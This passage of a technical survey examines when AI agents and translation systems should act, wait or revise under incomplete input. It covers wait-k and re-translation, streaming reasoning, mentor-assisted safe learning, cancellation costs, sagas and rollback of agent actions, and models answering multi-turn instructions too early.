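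Ma and colleagues reduce the problem by training the model on partial sentences, so it learns to anticipate. In their example, the Chinese word for "meet" comes at the end of a sentence about President Bush meeting Putin in Moscow. Their wait-2 system writes "met" after only four Chinese words, because many sentences in its training data begin similarly. An ordinary model made to follow the same rule produces nonsense. The table gives their Chinese-to-English results in BLEU, a score out of 100 for how closely a translation matches human ones.

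| k | Model trained with the same k | Ordinary model forced to wait only k words |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 34.1 | 21.8 |
| 3 | 36.7 | 30.2 |
| 5 | 37.8 | 36.0 |
| 9 | 41.0 | 39.9 |
| Whole sentence | 43.2 | 43.2 |

Training matters most when the lag is shortest. Wait-k fixes that lag in advance, but unlike the ski-rental rule, it doesn't guarantee how bad the result can get. If the woman in the German sentence had done something unusual to the car, the system would probably have guessed the wrong verb, and no formula limits how much that error matters to the listener.

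Even the fixed lag causes trouble with speech, where a system counts pieces of audio instead of words. *Streaming Speech-to-Text Translation with a SpeechLLM* (Parcollet, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports that the rule forces the model to invent words if someone switches on the microphone a few seconds before the speaker starts. The same can happen when the speaker hesitates. With a fast speaker, the system falls further and further behind and begins to leave out phrases.

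An adaptive policy uses what the system has read so far to decide when to write. *Redefining Machine Simultaneous Interpretation* (2026) includes a word-by-word record of a language model translating English into Chinese. The system reads "we", "trained", "the" and "language" without writing anything. After reading "model", which completes the clause, it writes the Chinese for "we trained the language model" all at once. *Dynamic Lagging using Stable-Prefix Training for Simultaneous Translation* (2026) instead trains a model on "stable" beginnings of translations, which are tied to the translation of the full sentence.

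Developers can also train a model to write a special wait token when it needs more input. *TransLLaMa* (2024) fine-tuned language models this way. In one example, the system has read "I like to have" and written the Russian for "I like", and it waits for more input. Russian uses different verbs for having tea and having a car, and the system writes "to drink tea" once it has read "tea".

Parcollet and colleagues apply the idea to speech. To make training examples, they match each phrase of the translation to the last word of the corresponding phrase in the original, and insert wait tokens so that no word appears before the speaker has said what it translates. When the trained system outputs a wait token, it receives another piece of audio, typically 0.64 seconds long. A setting called the wait penalty makes waiting less likely, so a developer can trade quality for speed. With a delay of one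 to two seconds, the system comes close to the quality of one that receives the whole utterance before translating.

These systems handle pauses and word order better than wait-k, but they lack its fixed lag. Their delay depends on the model's estimate of whether it has enough input, the same estimate that holding back requires.

### Reasoning while the input arrives

Models can also use the waiting time to think. Tong, Fan and colleagues (2025), in *StreamingThinker*, trained small Qwen3 models to write a short piece of reasoning after each sentence of a problem, while the next sentence is still arriving. When the input ends, the model can answer at once, first reason about the problem as a whole, or also check its own reasoning. The researchers fed in text at 150 words a minute, about the speed of speech. On a set of school mathematics problems, the model with 4 billion parameters gave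 these results:

| Method | Correct answers | Delay before the answer |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary model that reads everything, then reasons | 85.5% | 47.7 seconds |
| StreamingThinker, answering at once | 42.1% | 0.7 seconds |
| StreamingThinker, reasoning about the whole problem first | 84.2% | 6.0 seconds |
| StreamingThinker, also checking its reasoning | 85.6% | 9.8 seconds |

The comparison unfairly favours the new method, because the ordinary model had no extra training. An ordinary version trained on a larger model's reasoning got 89.0 per cent right. Streaming therefore seems to lower accuracy by about three percentage points on this test, but the wait is much shorter.

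The low score for answering at once shows how much depends on the final step. While the input is arriving, the model mostly does intermediate sums and keeps track of who has what. It leaves the conclusion until the end, so this early work gives the user nothing to rely on. The model also works faster when it knows the question from the start. The most careful version took 9.8 seconds when the question came first and 20.5 seconds when it came last, with similar accuracy.

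In *Multi-Stream LLMs*, Su, Yang and colleagues (2026) go further and let the model write to the user while the user is still writing. Their models replace the usual single sequence of text with separate streams for the user's input, the model's output and sometimes its private reasoning. At each step, the model reads a new token from every input stream and can add one to every output stream, based on what all the streams contained before that step.

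The researchers compared these models with ones they had trained in the usual single-stream format. For the version with 4 billion parameters, the results were:

| Test | Accuracy, single stream | Accuracy, several streams | Delay, single stream | Delay, several streams |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| School mathematics (GSM8K) | 89.4% | 88.9% | 20.2 s | 14.5 s |
| Harder mathematics (MATH500) | 60.8% | 64.0% | 45.8 s | 26.5 s |
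| Questions about a text (SQuAD) | 75.1% | 74.7% | 9.7 s | 5.5 s |

In another test, a third stream checked the solution while the model was still writing it. The model solved logic problems with 65.6 per cent accuracy and a delay of 79 seconds. A single-stream model that checked its work afterwards took 133 seconds and was 65.2 per cent accurate.

One of the paper's illustrations shows why a model might need to speak early. A user is describing how they mixed bleach with an ammonia-based cleaner, which produces a toxic gas. While they are still typing that it is working great, the model interrupts to tell them to stop and leave. A false alarm would briefly annoy the user, but waiting for the end of the message could do much more harm. Su and colleagues note that their models are small and had little training. Their results are also averages over test questions, so they don't provide a worst-case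 guarantee as a ski-rental rule does.

### Bold and cautious agents

An agent that has committed to a plan also needs a rule for how often to reconsider it. Kinny and Georgeff (1991), in *Commitment and Effectiveness of Situated Agents*, studied this in Tileworld, a simulated grid where an agent moves tiles into holes that appear and disappear. A bold agent finishes its plan before reconsidering, while a cautious one reconsiders before every step. According to *An Architectural Approach to Ensuring Consistency in Hierarchical Execution* (2011), they found that bold agents did better when the world changed slowly and cautious agents when it changed fast. When the world changes fast, a bold agent may keep carrying a tile towards a hole that has disappeared.

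A later experiment had a different result. In *Filtering as a Reasoning-Control Strategy*, Pollack used a richer version of Tileworld and ran 51 trials of each combination of 14 degrees of commitment and 11 speeds of change. The most committed agent did better than the least committed one at every speed, though the difference was not statistically significant at the slowest and fastest. The most committed agent's advantage grew and then shrank as the world changed faster.

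Pollack attributes this to two competing effects. Reconsidering takes time, and the agent has less time to spare in a faster world, so commitment becomes more useful. But the agent also completes fewer of its tasks in a faster world, so ignoring a better opportunity hurts its performance more. The design of the agents may explain some of the disagreement with the earlier result. In Pollack's approach, a committed agent is not completely bold, because it will consider a new option that conflicts with its plan if the option looks important enough to trigger an override.

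Both experiments support committing to a plan when the world changes at a slow or moderate pace and thinking takes a long time. They apply less to an office agent that can check for new messages in a fraction of a second, because the argument for committing depends mostly on how long reconsidering takes.

### Losses that an agent can't make up for

The guarantees so far depend on a limit to the loss from a single decision. The skier knows the price of the skis, and the regret bound assumes that each loss lies between 0 and 1, where 1 is the worst possible outcome. If that outcome is destroying a company's only customer database, a regret of 34 allows for 34 destroyed databases, even though the average loss over a million otherwise harmless decisions would still be very low.

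Judging an agent by its regret also assumes that it can carry on and do better next time. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) illustrates the difficulty with a problem called "Heaven or Hell". One action leads to high rewards forever and the other to low rewards forever. The agent can't tell which is which without trying one, and it can't undo the choice. Under some definitions of regret, even an agent in Hell counts as a success, because the comparison is only with what it could still achieve from there.

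An earlier paper had proposed letting the agent ask someone. In Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024), in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, the agent faces T situations in turn. In each one it either acts or asks a mentor, who shows it what to do. The payoff of an action is the probability that it avoids catastrophe, meaning any harm that nobody can repair. The agent's overall chance of avoiding catastrophe is the product of these payoffs:

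μ₁ × μ₂ × … × μ_T

Small risks matter because the chances of avoiding catastrophe at each step are multiplied together. An agent that is 99.9 per cent safe at each step has only a 37 per cent chance of getting through 1,000 steps. Regret is the mentor's chance of avoiding catastrophe minus the agent's. The goal is for total regret to approach zero as the number of steps, T, grows, while the agent asks for help in a smaller and smaller share of situations. The agent never observes the payoffs, because in real life one sees whether a disaster happened but not how likely it was.

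Their first theorem shows that if the mentor's behaviour can be arbitrarily complicated, any agent that asks the mentor for help in a shrinking share of situations will, in the worst case, almost certainly cause a catastrophe, even if the mentor is perfectly safe. The proof divides the possible situations into many small regions, each with its own correct action. An agent that seldom asks never learns the right action for most regions and has to guess. Each wrong guess carries only a small risk, but together they make a catastrophe almost certain.

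The positive theorem applies when the mentor's behaviour belongs to a known class of policies that is simple enough to learn (one with finite Littlestone dimension, or with finite VC dimension if the situations don't cluster too tightly). The agent runs a version of multiplicative weights with the candidate policies as its experts. It asks the mentor occasionally, at random, to find out which policies are right. It also asks whenever its chosen policy recommends an action that the mentor has not shown it in a similar enough situation. The weights limit how many mistakes the agent makes, and the second kind of question limits how dangerous each mistake can be. Both the regret and the share of situations in which the agent asks approach zero.

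The theorem requires a mentor who is available whenever the agent asks, follows a fixed policy, and answers before the agent acts. The mentor needn't be perfect, but the agent learns only to be about as safe as the mentor, so the researchers say that high-stakes uses need someone who is almost always safe. What the mentor does in one situation must also be nearly as safe in similar ones. Formally, if the agent is in situation x and copies the mentor's action from situation x′, the loss of safety must be at most L × ‖x − x′‖, where L is a constant and ‖x − x′‖ is the distance between the two situations. This may fail for a software agent. Two commands can differ by a single character when one lists a folder and the other deletes it, so the agent would need a measure of distance that puts them far apart.

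The guarantee also weakens quickly as situations become more complicated. If each situation is described by n numbers, the bound on the number of questions over T situations grows in proportion to T^((4n+1)/(4n+2)). Leaving out constants and slower-growing factors, the bound for a million situations is about 100,000 questions when n is 1 and about 720,000 when n is 10. Describing an office agent's situation would probably take far more than ten numbers.

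Plaut and colleagues extended the result in 2025 to agents that must earn rewards as well as avoid disaster, in a world where some actions cannot be undone and nobody resets the agent. Their agent's average reward approaches the mentor's, and the agent again needs help less and less often.

Asking a mentor before an unfamiliar and possibly irreparable action is close to what supporters of holding back recommend. The theorems add a rule for when to ask and a limit on the number of questions. But the model assumes the mentor answers at once, so the guarantee doesn't cover an agent that has to wait until morning for a reply.

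## The case for acting provisionally and revising

An agent that would otherwise wait until morning for an answer could act on its best guess now and correct the result if the answer contradicts it. The argument is that a mistake does little harm if the agent reverses it in time, and a correct guess avoids the whole delay. How well this works depends less on the agent's first choice than on how hard that choice is to undo. Live captions are the easiest case, because changing text on a screen takes almost no effort.

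### Captions that rewrite themselves

A wait-k translator can only add words to its translation. A captioning system can instead start over whenever a new word arrives, translating everything it has heard so far and replacing the old caption. This method, called re-translation, gives viewers something to read immediately, and the final caption doesn't have to keep any early guesses. But it needs more computing, and the caption keeps changing while people read it.

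Arivazhagan, Cherry and colleagues (2020), in *Re-translation versus Streaming for Simultaneous Translation*, compared this method with systems that never revise. They measure how much a caption changes by its normalised erasure:

NE = (1/J) × Σᵢ [ |oᵢ₋₁| − |LCP(oᵢ, oᵢ₋₁)| ]

Here oᵢ is the caption after i words of the original, |o| is a caption's length in words, and LCP is the longest beginning that two captions share. The sum runs from the second word of the original to the last, and J is the length of the final caption. In other words, one counts the words the system deletes from the end of each caption before writing the next, and divides the total by the number of words in the final version. The paper's example is a German sentence about cancer drugs:

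| German word read | Caption | Words erased |
|---|---|---|
| Neue | New | – |
| Arzneimittel | New Medicines | 0 |
| könnten | New Medicines | 0 |
| Lungen- | New drugs may be lung | 1 |
| und | New drugs could be lung and | 3 |
| Eierstockkrebs | New drugs may be lung and ovarian cancer | 4 |
| verlangsamen | New drugs may slow lung and ovarian cancer | 5 |

The system erases 13 words and the final caption has eight, so NE = 13/8 = 1.625. The last step only replaces "be" with "slow", but it adds five erased words because the measure counts every word from the first change onward as erased.

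Arivazhagan and colleagues are just as strict about delay, counting a word as delivered only when it and everything before it have stopped changing. The last five words of the caption therefore count as delivered only when the German verb arrives at the end of the sentence, although "lung" has been on the screen since the fourth word. Revision gives the viewer a rough version to read in the meantime, but it doesn't make the correct verb appear any sooner.

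The system can make the captions steadier by favouring translations that begin the same way as the previous one, and by keeping the caption a few words behind the speaker. *Re-Translation Strategies For Long Form, Simultaneous, Spoken Language Translation* (2019) reports that a new search method reduced instability by a factor of up to 100.

With erasure below 0.2, or less than one deleted word for every five in the final caption, re-translation beat wait-k at the same delay. It roughly matched MILk, a more sophisticated system that adapts its delay to the sentence. The freedom to revise explains only part of its advantage over wait-k, because re-translation won at almost every delay even when the researchers didn't let it revise at all. They attribute much of its success to training on sentences cut off at random points, and without that training it did far worse.

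Re-translation also works with any translation model, so a developer can switch to a better one without redesigning the system. The extra computing matters little for captions. A 20-word sentence may need 20 translations, but modern hardware can produce each in about a tenth of a second.

The researchers scored only the final captions for quality. Erasure measures how many words changed, but not whether anyone had already relied on the withdrawn text.

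### Keeping track of what depends on what

A caption is easy to replace because nothing else in the system depends on it. A spoken assistant is harder to correct because several of its parts may have used a word before the speech recogniser revises it. *A General, Abstract Model of Incremental Dialogue Processing* (Schlangen and Skantze, 2009) describes a recogniser that first recognises "four" and then, as more sound arrives, revises it to "forty".

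In their model, each part of the system produces small pieces of information called incremental units, and each unit has links to the units it came from. The system can add a unit, revoke it, or commit to it, which is a guarantee never to revoke it. Suppose a user is ordering forty chairs:

1. The speech recogniser adds "four". The part that interprets language adds "quantity: 4" and links it to that word. The planner adds a reply about four chairs and links it to the quantity.
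2. More sound arrives. The recogniser revokes "four" and adds "forty".
3. The system follows the links from "four" and revokes the quantity and the reply. It then builds new ones from "forty".

Revoking "four" is a support withdrawal, which removes a piece of evidence for a conclusion without asserting that the conclusion is false. If the user had also typed a 4 into an order form, the quantity might still be right, and the system could rebuild it from the form.

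Schlangen and Skantze used the model in a system that takes down dictated numbers. The system waits for two seconds of silence before committing to the words it has recognised, but its other parts start work on each word immediately. It can respond in about 200 milliseconds, compared with at least 750 for typical systems that wait for a pause. Sometimes the recogniser revokes a word after the system has spoken. The system can't revoke its own speech, so it has to correct itself aloud.

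Kennington, Lison and Schlangen (2025) apply the same idea to a robot in *Prior Lessons of Incremental Dialogue and Robot Action Management*. A person asks the robot to move the green box, but it hears "grey", sets off towards a grey box and begins to announce what it is doing. If the correction arrives in time, the robot can turn round and end its sentence with the right colour. Kennington and colleagues argue that current language models can't do this because they process text in one direction and have no way to revoke part of it.

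That is true of a single pass through the text, but a developer can correct the input and run the model again from the beginning, as re-translation does. Tong and colleagues note that the computation needed to reprocess everything limits this method when the context is long or the system has to respond in real time. The missing links between conclusions and the information they were based on are a more serious problem for agents. An agent's context might contain a wrong delivery address, three calculations based on it and a draft email that uses the results. Unless a developer has added a record of which parts depend on which, the agent has to reread the context to find what the error affected.

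### Cancelling a choice for a fee

Captions and internal notes are easy to change. When a choice involves other people, an agent may have to pay to cancel it. In the secretary problem, from the previous section, the agent can't cancel at all, and the rule for choosing can fail badly if the offers arrive in an unlucky order. *Randomized Online Algorithms for the Buyback Problem* (Ashwinkumar and Kleinberg, 2009) studies a seller who can cancel a sale.

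Suppose an agent is selling a used machine and bids arrive one at a time. It must accept or reject each bid on the spot, and a rejected bid is gone for good. It can cancel an accepted bid when a better one arrives, but must pay the disappointed buyer a fraction f of that buyer's bid. A good rule is to switch only when a new bid is at least r times the current one. With a fee of one third and r = 2, the agent handles four bids like this:

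| Bid | Decision | Fee paid |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | Accept | – |
| 50 | Reject, because it is less than 60 | – |
| 70 | Accept, and cancel the bid of 30 | 10 |
| 130 | Reject, because it is less than 140 | – |

The agent ends up with 70 − 10 = 60, when the best bid in hindsight was 130. It does better than a seller who had to keep the first bid, and the rule limits how much it can lose in any order of bids:

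1. Suppose the agent ends with a bid of v. Each bid it cancelled was at most 1/r of the one that replaced it, so the cancelled bids add up to at most v/r + v/r² + … = v/(r − 1).
2. The fees are therefore at most f × v/(r − 1), and the agent keeps at least v × (1 − f/(r − 1)).
3. The agent rejected a bid only if it was less than r times the current one, so the best bid was at most r × v.
4. The competitive ratio, which here is the best bid divided by what the agent keeps, is at most r/(1 − f/(r − 1)).

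This limit is lowest when r = 1 + f + √(f(1 + f)), which gives a ratio of 1 + 2f + 2√(f(1 + f)). No deterministic rule can guarantee a lower ratio. A seller who uses randomness can do better on average, provided the bids don't depend on the seller's random choices.

| Fee as a share of the cancelled bid | Switch when the new bid is | Best ratio without randomness | Best ratio with randomness |
|---|---|---|---|
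| 0 | any higher | 1 | 1 |
| 12.5% | 1.5 times as high | 2 | 1.57 |
| 33.3% | twice as high | 3 | 1.96 |
| 80% | three times as high | 5 | 2.51 |

With free cancellation, the agent is guaranteed to do as well as a seller who knew every bid in advance. This guarantee weakens as the fee grows and disappears when cancellation is impossible. *Prophet Inequalities with Cancellation Costs* (2024) gives the best ratio for every fee when the offers are random rather than worst-case.

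Free cancellation helps less when an agent has several resources to allocate. Ekbatani, Feng and Niazadeh (2022), in *Online Resource Allocation with Cancellations*, show that an agent that assigns customers to resources without randomness can't guarantee a competitive ratio better than 2, even if cancelling is free. It may assign a customer to a resource that a later customer needs, and by then the alternatives may no longer help. Their examples include airlines and hotels that overbook and then compensate the people they turn away.

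The fee in these models represents all the harm a cancellation causes. Ekbatani and colleagues warn that frequent cancellations also annoy customers and damage trust in the market. An agent that counted only the refund would cancel too often.

### Undoing a job that others have already seen

Many of an agent's jobs involve multiple actions, and when one fails, the agent may have to undo several of them. Database designers faced this problem in the 1980s with jobs that took hours or days. They usually kept a job undoable by locking every record it used until it finished, but a long job would then delay everyone else who needed those records.

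Garcia-Molina and Salem (1987), in *SAGAS*, proposed splitting a long job into short transactions, each of which finishes and releases its records at once. They called such a job a saga. For each transaction Tᵢ, the programmer also writes a compensating transaction Cᵢ that undoes its effect. The system then guarantees that one of two sequences will run:

- T₁, T₂, …, Tₙ, if everything succeeds
- T₁, …, Tⱼ, Cⱼ, …, C₁, if the job has to stop after step j

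An agent that has booked a flight and a hotel but can't get a hire car would cancel the hotel and then the flight.

Compensation often can't just restore the old data. Suppose a flight has 50 reservations, the saga adds one, and another customer then books a seat, making 52. If the saga reset the count to 50, the other customer's reservation would no longer be counted. The saga has to subtract one instead, leaving 51.

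Garcia-Molina and Salem also allow save-points, so that a failure late in the job doesn't mean undoing all of it. If the job fails during step 4 and has a save-point after step 2, the system compensates for step 3 and restarts from the save-point. If the compensation fails because of a programming error, the system can neither finish the job nor undo it. They suggest writing a backup version of the compensation or having a person fix it. Some actions are hard to compensate for. A second letter can explain a mistake in the first, and a bank can stop a cheque, but they note that firing a missile may be impossible to undo.

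Programmers still use sagas, which undo the completed steps of a failed job by running compensating actions. Stonebraker, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Consistency and Correctness in Data-Oriented Workflow Systems*, warn that compensation alone doesn't guarantee the right result when other people act in the meantime. Suppose a job raises a salary of 1,000 by 10 per cent, to 1,100, and somebody else then adds 5. If the job fails and the system divides the new salary by 1.1 to undo the 10 per cent rise, the result is 1,004.55. The correct salary is 1,005, as if the failed job had never run.

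Stonebraker and colleagues recommend putting any irreversible step in a program last, so that the earlier steps can still be undone if something goes wrong. Supporters of holding back would agree. Stonebraker and colleagues also estimate that the intended work makes up about 10 per cent of such a program and error handling about 90 per cent. This is a problem for an agent that plans as it goes along, because no programmer has written the steps to undo its actions in advance. Unless its tools include those steps, the agent has to devise them after something has gone wrong.

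### Rolling back to just before the earliest conflict

Zhai and colleagues build on sagas to work out what an agent should do when a user changes the task halfway through. If an earlier action conflicts with the revised task, the cost depends on which of their four classes it belongs to:

| Class | Example | If it conflicts with the revised task |
|---|---|---|
| Idempotent | Reading a file | No cost |
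| Reversible | Creating a file | Usually a small cost |
| Compensable | Booking a ticket | A cost that no method can avoid |
| Irreversible | Settling a payment | The agent can't fully satisfy the revised task |

("Idempotent" normally means that doing something twice has the same effect as doing it once. Switching on a setting fits that definition but does change something. Zhai and colleagues use the word only for actions that change nothing.)

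An agent can change course only to the extent that its earlier actions can be undone. Using a better model doesn't make it possible to unsend an email, but developers can make some actions reversible by giving the agent tools with a cancel function.

When a revision arrives, the agent has to choose how far back to go. Zhai and colleagues define the adaptation cost as:

adaptation cost = cost of compensation + cost of discarded work

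Their rule is to return to the point just before the earliest compensable or irreversible action that conflicts with the revised task. Suppose an agent is planning an indoor dinner. It spends eight steps on searches and drafts, then emails a proposal in step 9, books a room in step 10 and orders catering in step 11. The user now asks for an outdoor barbecue. The agent proceeds as follows:

1. It goes through its compensable and irreversible actions from the beginning and asks a language model whether each one still fits the task. It stops at the first that doesn't, which is the email in step 9.
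2. It undoes or compensates for everything from that step on. Here it corrects the email and cancels the room and the catering. For an irreversible action, it needs some other fallback.
3. It cuts its context back to the end of step 8 and makes a new plan for the barbecue.

Returning to the end of step 8 minimises the adaptation cost. Returning to any point after step 9 would be invalid because the conflicting email would remain in the agent's history. If the agent went back further than the end of step 8, it would have to discard at least as much work and compensate for at least as many actions.

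The proof assumes that only compensable and irreversible actions can make a return point invalid. But suppose the agent saved a budget for the indoor dinner in step 6. Saving a file is reversible, so the agent doesn't check it for conflicts, and the outdated budget is still there when it plans the barbecue. The new plan may replace it, but the rule doesn't ensure that.

The published algorithm also undoes actions from oldest to newest, whereas a saga undoes them from newest to oldest. The saga's order is safer when later actions depend on earlier ones. For example, an agent that created a folder and then put a file in it should remove the file before the folder.

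Zhai and colleagues also propose a reversibility ratio, the share of an agent's available tools that are idempotent or reversible. They argue that if this ratio is ρ, at least (1 − ρ) × n of an agent's n actions should have unavoidable costs. This doesn't follow, because the ratio counts tools, not how often the agent uses them. An agent with three search tools and one email tool has a ratio of 0.75. If it searches 20 times and sends one email, the formula predicts at least five such actions, but there is only one.

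### What happened in 1,008 simulated runs

Zhai and colleagues tested the rule on an agent that used the language model DeepSeek-V3 to plan events, arrange travel, and write and publish reports. Each task had 12 to 15 steps and used simulated tools. Immediately after the agent's first compensable or irreversible action, the user sent a revision designed to contradict that action. Another copy of the DeepSeek model scored each result from 1 to 5 against the revised task, taking into account the emails the agent had sent and the bookings and payments it had made.

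There were 1,008 runs, with 144 for each of seven ways of responding. The table gives the averages for the five main ways. The token counts include tokens used for scoring and checking for conflicts.

| What the agent did | Quality | Steps discarded | Total steps | Tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knew about the revision from the start | 3.79 | 0 | 18.0 | 77,100 |
| Rolled back to before the earliest conflict | 3.07 | 0.78 | 27.6 | 136,800 |
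| Undid everything and restarted | 3.17 | 11.41 | 30.2 | 116,600 |
| Carried on with the revision added to the task | 2.78 | 0 | 28.2 | 137,000 |
| Ignored the revision | 1.99 | 0 | 22.9 | 110,000 |

The rule produced about the same quality as a restart and discarded far less work. The difference in discarded work was almost guaranteed, because the revision always arrived immediately after the action it contradicted. The rule therefore had about one step to discard, while a restart always discards everything. The rule did not make the whole job much shorter, since a restarted agent took only 2.6 more steps in total and used 15 per cent fewer tokens.

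The quality scores say more about whether rolling back helps. The rule scored 0.29 higher than carrying on without rollback, but the difference depended on the kind of revision:

| Revision | Rolled back | Carried on | Restarted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Added a requirement | 3.60 | 3.63 | 3.34 |
| Tightened a requirement | 2.72 | 1.92 | 2.93 |
| Replaced a requirement | 2.93 | 2.72 | 3.08 |
| Cancelled a requirement | 2.94 | 2.80 | 3.46 |
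| Changed the order of priorities | 3.11 | 2.93 | 3.22 |

Rollback helped most when the user tightened a requirement, such as by setting a budget limit. It didn't help when the user only added something, such as another group of guests, because the agent could send another invitation without withdrawing the earlier ones. The proof leaves this option out because it covers only return points that remove every conflict.

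The result also depended on the model. In 300 runs with Claude Haiku 4.5, the rule scored 2.07, a restart 2.48, carrying on 1.88 and ignoring the revision 2.08. On average, then, rolling back was no better than ignoring the revision. Zhai and colleagues explain that rollback helps only if the model can make a coherent new plan afterwards.

Because the tools were simulated, no recipient acted on a withdrawn proposal and no hotel had its own reasons to refuse a cancellation. The experiment shows that an agent can use an undo function when it has one, but not how often real people and companies would accept the correction.

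### What an undo button is worth

The example of the agent that is 60 per cent sure shows how cheap and reliable undoing has to be. With 100 to gain or lose, acting at once was worth 20 and waiting for the user's message was worth 50. Now suppose the agent can act at once and, if the message shows that it was wrong, undo the action at a cost of u. If it always notices its mistakes, acting is worth:

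0.6 × 100 − 0.4 × u = 60 − 0.4u

Acting is worth more than waiting, which is worth 50, if u, the loss from undoing the action, is less than 25. Acting is worth 52 when u is 20 and 58 when u is 5.

The agent may not notice every mistake, however. Let d be the share of mistakes that it notices and undoes, while each of the others still loses it 100. Acting is then worth:

60 − 0.4 × [d × u + (1 − d) × 100] = 20 + 0.4 × d × (100 − u)

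With u = 20, this is 20 + 32d, so acting beats waiting only if d is more than 0.9375, which means the agent has to catch about 94 per cent of its mistakes. The table gives the required share for other values of u.

| Cost of undoing | Share of mistakes the agent must catch |
|---|---|
| 0 | 75% |
| 5 | 79% |
| 10 | 83% |
| 20 | 94% |
| 25 or more | Acting is never better |

Even if mistakes take no effort to undo, acting provisionally isn't justified when the agent misses more than a quarter of them. The share of mistakes that models catch therefore matters as much as how hard the mistakes are to undo, and measured retraction rates give some idea of that share.

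These figures assume that an agent that waits always reads the user's message correctly. Suppose instead that it is just as likely to miss a contradiction as an agent that has already acted. When it misses one, it goes ahead with its original reading and loses 100. Waiting is then worth:

60 − 0.4 × (1 − d) × 100 − 10 = 10 + 40d

With an undo cost of 20, acting is worth 20 + 32d, which is more than waiting is worth for every value of d. For example, if both agents catch 80 per cent of contradictions, acting is worth 45.6 and waiting 42. The 94 per cent requirement no longer applies, because poor reading now also harms the agent that waits.

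The choice between waiting and acting provisionally depends on whether having already acted makes a model worse at recognising that it was wrong. If it does, waiting helps the agent avoid getting stuck on a mistaken first impression. Otherwise, waiting only spares the agent the work of undoing its action, so an agent that can easily undo its actions has little reason to wait.

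## Can a model tell when it has seen enough to answer?

Waiting for more information helps an agent only if it can tell when it has enough. In Wald's sequential test, the designer supplies the probabilities that determine when to stop. A language model reading a half-finished request has to judge for itself whether anything important is missing. If it answers too soon and gets it wrong, it may stick with that answer even after the missing information arrives.

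### Instructions in pieces

Laban, Hayashi and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation*, took tasks that models could already do and spread the instructions over several messages. In one task, the user first asks how long it will be before Jay is ready for a snowball fight. Later messages add that he is fighting his sister, that he makes 20 snowballs an hour, that he wants 60, and that two melt every 15 minutes. A model that answers just before the last message will probably answer three hours. The correct answer is five, because eight snowballs melt every hour, so Jay gains only 12.

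Another language model played the user and revealed at most one piece of information per message. The researchers didn't tell the tested model that more information was coming. The tested model could answer any number of times, and the conversation ended when it answered correctly or the user had nothing left to reveal, so an early wrong answer carried no direct penalty.

The experiment used 600 instructions for six kinds of task: writing Python functions, writing database queries, calling software tools, solving school maths problems, describing tables and summarising sets of about 20 documents. It tested 15 models, with ten runs per instruction, for a total of more than 200,000 conversations. Scores were 39 per cent lower on average when the instructions came in pieces. The models kept 95 per cent of their original score when they received the same pieces as a list in a single message,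 so rewording the instructions explains little of the fall.

Laban and colleagues divided the loss into two parts, using the ten scores for each instruction:

- aptitude = the 90th percentile of the scores
- unreliability = the 90th percentile minus the 10th percentile

When instructions came in pieces, aptitude fell by 16 per cent and unreliability rose by 112 per cent. The models could still do most of the tasks on a good run, but good and bad runs of the same instruction differed by about 50 points. Removing the deliberate randomness from text generation didn't solve this. It reduced unreliability to 7 points for GPT-4o-mini and 3 for GPT-4o when the instructions were complete, but unreliability was still about 30 points when they came in pieces, because a small difference in an early reply can alter everything that follows.

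Models scored lower when they answered early. In the programming and mathematics tasks, they averaged 30.9 points when they first tried to answer in the first fifth of the conversation, and 64.4 when they waited until the last fifth. (In the other four tasks, they usually tried to answer after the first message.) Laban and colleagues think that models fill gaps in the instructions with guesses and then fail to discard them. There is some support for this in the programs, where even the correct ones were 27 per cent longer than correct programs written from complete instructions. But the researchers didn't control when a model answered, and the problems that models answered early may also have been harder.

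Splitting the input doesn't always do harm. GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini translated a German document about as well when it arrived two sentences at a time as when it arrived all at once, because a new sentence rarely changes the right translation of an earlier one. Splitting does harm when a late piece changes the whole answer, as the melting snowballs do.

The strongest models in this experiment were GPT-4.1, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, all from the first half of 2025, so the scores are out of date. Later work has tested whether training can remove the problem and whether newer models still have it.

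### Teaching a model to wait

*Found in Conversation* (Chen, Wu and Leskovec, 2026) starts from the fact that the same model does well when it gets everything in one message. The model already has the ability, so training only has to get it to use that ability in a conversation.

Telling a model to wait gave mixed results. When instructed not to answer until the user had stated every necessary value, the 14-billion-parameter Phi-4 improved from 61.2 to 67.9 per cent on mathematics problems given in pieces, but Llama-3.1-8B fell from 44.7 to 31.3 per cent. When a separate step required Llama to judge whether it had enough information before answering, it got only 4.4 per cent of the problems right, presumably because it hardly ever judged the information sufficient.

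The training has two stages:

1. The model learns from example conversations in which the assistant puts off answering until the last piece arrives. Some of the later replies ask for a particular missing fact. Nearly all the final answers are ones that the model itself got right when it saw all the pieces in one message.
2. A frozen copy of the original model reads the pieces in one message and writes an answer. The model in training reads the same pieces spread over a conversation, along with its own earlier replies. The training then pushes its probabilities for each token of the answer towards those of the copy.

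The second stage minimises the average difference between the two sets of probabilities:

loss = (1/n) × Σₜ D(cₜ, mₜ)

Here n is the number of tokens in the answer, cₜ and mₜ are the probabilities that the copy and the model in training give to each possible t-th token, and D is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is 0 when cₜ and mₜ are identical. The copy has no more facts or ability than the model in training, but it receives the facts in a more convenient form.

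The table shows accuracy on 103 school mathematics problems. The last column is the improvement divided by the original gap in accuracy between giving a problem in one message and giving it in pieces.

| Model | One message, before training | In pieces, before training | In pieces, after training | Share of the gap closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 60.2% | 39.2% | 60.4% | 100% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 71.5% | 44.7% | 71.7% | 100% |
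| Qwen2.5-7B | 85.0% | 58.9% | 78.7% | 76% |
| OLMo-2-13B | 82.2% | 54.4% | 77.1% | 82% |
| Phi-4 | 89.4% | 61.2% | 82.4% | 75% |

Learning to wait was only part of the improvement. After the first stage alone, Llama-3.1-8B got 55.6 per cent. Before training, it had also made the opposite mistake, giving no answer in 22 per cent of conversations even after the user had revealed everything, and the full training reduced this to 3 per cent. The smallest model also improved, but it lost 7.6 points when it got all the pieces in one message.

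In the main experiments, the simulated user never corrects an earlier statement. Chen and colleagues added a test in which the user gives a false value, such as $250 for a pair of shoes, and later corrects it to $320. The trained Llama-3.1-8B got 69.5 per cent right, compared with 71.0 per cent on the same problems without false values. The test covered one model and 20 problems. The model had also learned to wait until the end to answer, so it probably had few answers to withdraw when the correction came.

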